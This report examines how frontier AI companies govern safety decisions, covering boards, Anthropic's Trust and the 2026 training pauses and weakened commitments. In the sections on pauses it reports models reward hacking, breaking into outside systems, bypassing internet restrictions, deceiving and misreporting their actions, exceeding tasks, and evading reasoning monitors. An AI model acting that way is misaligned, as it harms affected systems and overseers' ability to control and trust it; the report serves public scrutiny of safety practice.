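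Former OpenAI directors later testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports, in a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's move away from its charitable origins. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but it was not deciding whether particular models had gone through the proper review. The former directors had lost a struggle for control and had reason to defend their conduct, but they testified under oath. If their account is right, the approval process had a basic flaw, because directors learned about safety approvals from the executive whose decisions they were supposed to check. A board can fix this fairly easily by getting the records directly from the reviewers.

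### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own rules would allow it.

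This power is easier to use than the one the board had in 2023, because the committee can stop a single model without dismissing anybody. That gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. The veto is therefore hard to assess, because outsiders can't tell whether the committee never objects or wins every argument in private.

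The committee may also lack independence. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, points out that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Most of the people who would have to block a profitable model therefore also answer for the company's results. If the agreement got in the way of a stock market listing, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen it.

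The committee has less say over the rules. Material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document on OpenAI's legal duties, go to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the document does not require either body to approve them. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

### What public-benefit status permits

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

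This gives directors legal cover to lose money for safety. Anthropic tells investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes another passage, in which the company warns that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Shareholders who have read these warnings will find it hard to complain later that they expected profit to come first.

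The law does not make directors choose safety, though. A director who thinks humanity benefits most if Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals can vote for a fast release and still comply fully. Enforcement is also weak. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who fears a catastrophe cannot. At a listed company, shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares.

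A company can also give up the status. xAI, Musk's AI company, began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that its directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, which on paper is a much stricter duty than the ordinary status imposes.

### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

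Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of its safety policy. Under version 2.2 of that policy, which applied until 2026, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's protections were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. The officer's duties covered relevant training decisions as well as releases. The officer had more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer's approval was part of the decision.

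The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders kept roughly 240 million shares after the company's stock market listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, making each stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so their personal gain is much smaller than that. A co-founder can contradict the chief executive without fear of losing their job, but is also unusually attached to the company's success.

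Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Outside directors have much less at stake than the founders. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares, worth under $1 million at the offer price, though a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares.

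Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. It started with one of five board seats. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the Trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board.

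The trustees can't veto a model. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. To stop a release, the trustees would have to learn of the danger and then persuade or replace the directors they elected. The directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could work over several months against a management that had become reckless, but it is probably too slow to stop a release two weeks away.

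When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to the Trust, it called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's appointment fits that description, because a former central banker knows how to oversee an institution in a crisis but may depend on Anthropic's staff to explain whether a model is dangerous.

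### What the stock market listing did to the Trust

Before the listing, most doubts about the Trust were about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. A later post on ailabwatch, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from the Trust Agreement, which was not public.

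Fried considers the investors' power a strength. Fried's paper with Idan Reiter compares the Trust with the independent directors whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, then overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried argues that guardians who know investors can remove them will show restraint and so keep their influence.

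A safety veto matters most when it is very expensive, such as when a finished model worth billions looks dangerous and a rival is about to release its own. Guardians who back off whenever investors object strongly enough would back off then too, so that advice may suit an ice cream company better than an AI developer. Fried is right, however, that OpenAI's directors used their full power in 2023 and lost.

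Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Trust kept its main power and elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It now shares control with the founders, though the first draft of the prospectus gave control to the Trust alone. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains that a later draft added a single Class F share, which gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Those matters include the election of the other three directors. If the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportion as everyone else's.

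Under the new structure, public shareholders cannot outvote either the Trust or the founders. On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. The arrangement therefore works well if the main threat to safety comes from investors who want faster growth, but badly if the founders' own judgement slips, which is when a body of outsiders would be most useful.

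The listing also gave management a smaller concession. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, KSL reports. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will lapse and the Trust will hold the most power. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which usually makes a board slower to change.

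### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* names the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google as bodies that may approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert level. The power to approve a plan is stronger than the power to advise on it, but company executives lead these councils, and Google does not publish their individual decisions. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, and DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's Trust.

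Meta and xAI have published less about who decides. In Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team can request more tests, require more protections or approve a release. xAI's framework of the same year assigns particular risks to "risk owners" among its staff. Ownership is the larger obstacle to saying no at both companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, where a plan to preserve that control drew a legal challenge in Delaware in autumn 2026, according to The Legal 500. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, as The Straits Times notes. Either man can replace directors who refuse him a release.

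### Power over training

Most of these bodies have their clearest powers after a model has been built. OpenAI's rules also cover development at the Critical threshold. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Even at that threshold, the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive unless the board steps in.

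Boards influence training much earlier, when they approve spending. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Directors who approve this much spending have largely accepted that very large training runs will follow, long before anyone can test the resulting models. Some of the capacity will serve customers, and the contracts do not oblige Anthropic to train any particular model. Still, a safety committee needs to review these contracts too if it is to have a real say in what the company builds.

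## When have companies delayed, paused or withheld a model?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly interrupted training, discarded work or held back a model, citing safety. Most of the interruptions to training lasted between a few days and several weeks, and most came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI held back a release as early as 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text.

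The table lists the main cases of 2026.

| Month | Company | Trigger | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Mythos Preview gamed its rewards in training | No halt, but Anthropic discarded recent training | Three days of work lost |
| April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | General release | Until a safer version in June |
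| July | OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | Its largest training run and less secure work on Astra | Run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Claude models entered real systems during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, some longer |
| September | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its top models | Up to 11 days |
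| September | OpenAI | Deception and overreach in GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | A higher security and alignment standard | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

### Astra in August

Two events led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, staff concluded that Astra, which was still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI made this public the next day.

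OpenAI had already imposed a first round of restrictions after the break-in. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let projects resume one by one under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often by writing and running code, so a model that hacks well has many chances to escape.

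In response to the finding about Astra, OpenAI also paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work given priority.

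The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI said it had held back large runs for future versions of Astra for longer than the original two weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. In the same statement, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and declared the safeguards good enough for release. Astra came out on 3 September, four weeks after the warning, initially to a limited set of organisations, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026).

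OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had come at "great cost" but did not give a sum. Automated systems now watch a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions during training, and alert staff if something looks dangerous. OpenAI reported that these systems use about 20% as much computing power as the models they watch, so models running on 10,000 chips would need roughly 2,000 more for monitoring. This expense continues after training resumes, and over a year it may well exceed the cost of the two lost weeks.

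Astra is the clearest example of a company following a safety rule it had written earlier. OpenAI slowed development as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It acted on a suspicion, 25 days before it formally rated Astra Critical. But the events of August did not really test the framework's harder promise, to halt development of a Critical model, because smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls and OpenAI had decided the safeguards were sufficient by the time it rated the model Critical.

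OpenAI supported that decision with tests of Astra's behaviour. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident and added tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried those routes in 56% of tests, while Astra tried them in none.

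These results are encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledged that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers told them to. The publication Transformer noted that Astra often recognises when it is being tested, which makes its clean record on the tempting routes less convincing. OpenAI replied that Astra still breaks security restrictions less often than Sol, and that the company had seen the evasion mostly under adversarial instructions. The slowdown produced real safeguards, but OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough.

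### The September halt

On 20 September a research model in training used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, to get around OpenAI's internet restrictions and send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also gave up training the model that got around the restrictions, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

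OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once the model did, the argument for continuing no longer held. One practical use of a formal risk analysis is to identify in advance which discoveries should stop the work.

During the pause, OpenAI tested its security by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, some of which let them reach the internet. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

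There is some outside evidence that the company used the time well. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the problem. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

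OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, the time from the incident to the restart. The broader halt may have lasted only about six days, because Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. In that disclosure, OpenAI said its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

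The timing makes it harder to tell whether safety or public embarrassment led to the pause. Condon described pressure on AI companies from lawmakers, but President Trump was pushing in the opposite direction, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its internet controls. Two months later, it wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure.

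### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, while the halt was still in force, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. It also tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

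NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the new model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. That improvement might have contributed to the faults, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to work around a restriction.

When OpenAI cancelled, management was applying an alignment standard for releases that is separate from the framework's capability thresholds. Those thresholds didn't require the cancellation, because none of the framework's tracked categories covers a model's honesty with its users. According to IT之家, OpenAI later accepted in *Managing frontier AI risk* that requiring stronger evidence of alignment slows its releases.

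The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than the word "cancelled" suggests, because customers already had a new flagship model. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November, it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

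OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful. It intended GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and businesses will not want to delegate work to a model that misreports what it did. Still, OpenAI gave up the launch of a more capable product that was nearly ready for sale, which is about as direct a sacrifice as an outsider is likely to see in the months before a release.

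### Anthropic's repairs to training

Anthropic's first known intervention of 2026 was small, setting back the training of Mythos Preview by three days. In February, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both are signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without properly doing the task. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and continued training. Anthropic describes the episode in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

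The larger problem was the practice tasks, which engineers call environments. Each environment scores the model's work, and a badly designed one can reward cheating. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to tasks that did not work. Staff had to fix each one and have it recertified before it could return to training. The freeze applied to changes to the tasks, so it was narrower than a halt to all training.

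Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process earlier, after a similar error with a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even after the freeze, the new system had gaps. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use for longer.

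Anthropic later tested the effect of these faults by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then placing it in simulated hacking tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own rewards and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly in the hacking simulations. Training only on flawed tasks is an extreme case, but the result suggests that removing such tasks is a safety measure as well as ordinary quality control.

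A security drive that also began in April probably cost Anthropic more commercially. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

In July, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests. It paused outside tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, reinforcement learning in its riskier environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

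### Releasing a model to selected users

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, and it limited access to the model's full hacking ability through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 7 April it published a separate risk assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). According to the model's system card, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after an alignment review, so the restriction delayed only public access.

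Anthropic released a safer version in June, with extra safeguards against hacking. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Selected partners still had access to the version without those safeguards.

OpenAI and Google now both restrict who can use some of their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and plans wider access for defenders through its Daybreak programme. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which has looser restrictions on hacking, only to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. That comparison covers three companies and does not include Meta or xAI.

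Restricted access is easier for a company to accept than a halt in training, because the company can still use the model for its own work, supply the strongest version to trusted organisations and give everyone else a safer one. This approach makes sense against criminals, because defenders get time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. It offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves inside the company or at one of the trusted organisations.

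### The training run moved to January

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next frontier model at a much earlier stage, by moving the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so delaying it also delays everything that follows.

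Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei described as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

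Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. That makes it more precautionary than OpenAI's halts, although the summer's break-ins were still part of the context. Anthropic had written in August that the break-ins made better cyber defences even more urgent than it had believed.

IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that Anthropic is delaying its next major model but continuing smaller projects, and that it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of another while it continued testing.

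Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop a successor. This would give researchers time to examine the model first. Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's trial.

Six weeks is a meaningful concession if Amodei is right that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if its rivals carried on at full speed. But Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so its customers were not waiting for an overdue product. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares were up 8% at $99, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), though other factors may explain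 the rise.

### Rules, incidents and convenience

Of these delays, only the August slowdown over Astra followed clearly from a published capability threshold. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training, so its November delay was largely voluntary. A voluntary delay is better evidence of management's priorities than a required one, but it is less dependable because outsiders can't predict when management will make the same choice again.

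The most abrupt halts in training have followed incidents. The companies responded better than NASA, which kept flying the shuttle after it found damage to the O-rings. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of the Hugging Face incident and again after the September breach, and it used the second halt to look for weaknesses beyond the known one. But its models had already broken into another company's systems in July, before the first halt. A more cautious developer would have made the same repairs before giving such models the chance to break in.

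Politics may have influenced the timing, although the government does not appear to have demanded the Astra delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. By September, both companies' chief executives were also calling for the whole industry to slow down, which gave them a reason to show that they would do so themselves. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a similarly mixed view of Anthropic. He writes that it sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

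Commercial convenience is the hardest motive to rule out. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after launching its predecessor, and Anthropic announced its training delay three weeks after launching Fable 5.2. Both companies had a new model to sell, which made it easier to hold back. Their safety reasons may still be true, but neither company has yet shown what it would do if a rival were clearly ahead and it had no recent model of its own.

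Outsiders also usually can't measure a delay, because they can't see the original schedule. Anthropic announced its move from November to January on the last day of November, and its own statement is the only evidence of the original start date. Its decision in January will be easier to judge if it publishes the standards the work had to meet and the evidence that the work met them.

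## Do safety commitments survive when they become costly?

Companies have mostly kept their promises to publish safety frameworks and to add safeguards they could afford. They have been less reliable about promises to stop development. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause training when safeguards were not ready. Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI had earlier promised a fifth of its computing power to long-term safety research, but it apparently broke that promise within a year without formally changing it.

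### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over four years. This was more specific than most safety promises, and keeping it meant giving up chips that product teams and researchers training new models also wanted.

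The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike also wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

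The wording made the promise easy to put off. OpenAI had set no yearly amounts, so it could refuse each request and still say that later years would make up the difference. The 20% also covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If its total then grew tenfold, the full promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set limits by level of risk. According to *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The framework's April 2025 version replaced these limits with the current rule that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release.

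*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) presented the change as a retreat from the old "medium" limit. The change is smaller than that sounds, because the old score described the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new thresholds describe what the model can do without them. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but had safeguards that reliably prevented this, might have passed under both rules.

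The clause about rivals matters more. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions: it must check carefully that the danger really has changed, announce publicly that it is changing its requirements, conclude that doing so adds no meaningful amount to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

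The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, since it would expose OpenAI to criticism at an awkward moment. The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet the more reckless the rival is, because if the rival has already released a model that helps with an attack, a similar model from OpenAI adds little risk. The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but still lets it lower them most of the way there. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met all four conditions.

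Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone". OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. The old Critical threshold for persuasion, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. It now relies on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release.

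The timing is somewhat suspicious. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had rated its model GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, and the old rules would have restricted the release of a model rated one level higher. There is no public evidence that this influenced the decision. But a very persuasive model might also convince its overseers to lift restrictions, and OpenAI could easily have kept persuasion on its list of research categories.

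### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic said in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

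Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version built on this principle. Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger security than the company had, it would not train another model as capable. If a model in training became that capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until the security was in place. If a released model had inadequate protections, Anthropic would first try temporary measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not secure them.

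Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general rule. Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should have, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps this approach with some additions.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
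| Security is not ready for a model in training | "we will pause training" until it is | No general duty, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
| A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No separate exception, since no general duty to pause remains |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | The ordinary rule on pausing | "We will delay" until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
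| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | The ordinary rule on pausing | Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can |

The two remaining promises to delay cover unlikely situations. The first requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, but Amodei himself says the leaders are often only months apart. The second requires strong evidence that every such competitor is careful, so it doesn't apply if even one is careless. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is roughly the situation today.

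Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0 this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model could help a novice build a biological weapon without coming near that threshold. In version 3.4 Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

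In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish regular risk reports. It also publishes a list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publicly grades its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

### The smaller changes that came first

The 2026 revision followed several smaller ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception for competitors back to 2023. That year Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. By 2026 Anthropic treated competition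 as a reason not to make the commitment at all.

Anthropic changed other rules as it came closer to having to meet them. In 2023 it promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define each new level's tests in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, which *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) identifies as the first model to trigger ASL-3.

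Anthropic had a reasonable argument for changing the rule on insiders. The main danger at that level was that many novices would get help with weapons, and novices were more likely to get around the public model's safeguards than to steal its weights. But Anthropic made the change just before the rule would have applied. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has since written that protecting the weights even from technical staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Some people at the company had believed this was the goal, and under that stricter reading Anthropic might have had to delay or find temporary measures.

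Anthropic has also disclosed smaller lapses. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed tests. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also meant that the company loosened a deadline after missing it.

### Why Anthropic changed course

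Anthropic wanted to rewrite the policy before it reached levels at which it could not comply. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. The company therefore had little evidence to persuade other developers or a government more interested in competitiveness. The highest levels might also require security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible".

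Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then except to pause, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The old rules also put pressure on the people assessing risk. Williams and Freund note that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then accept a ruinous delay.

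The critics mostly accept that Anthropic could not have kept the old policy, but they object that the company let people rely on it. Mowshowitz welcomes the admission but writes that Anthropic broke important promises and made future trust harder. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Habryka nevertheless thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, and that it should answer for having made the promise.

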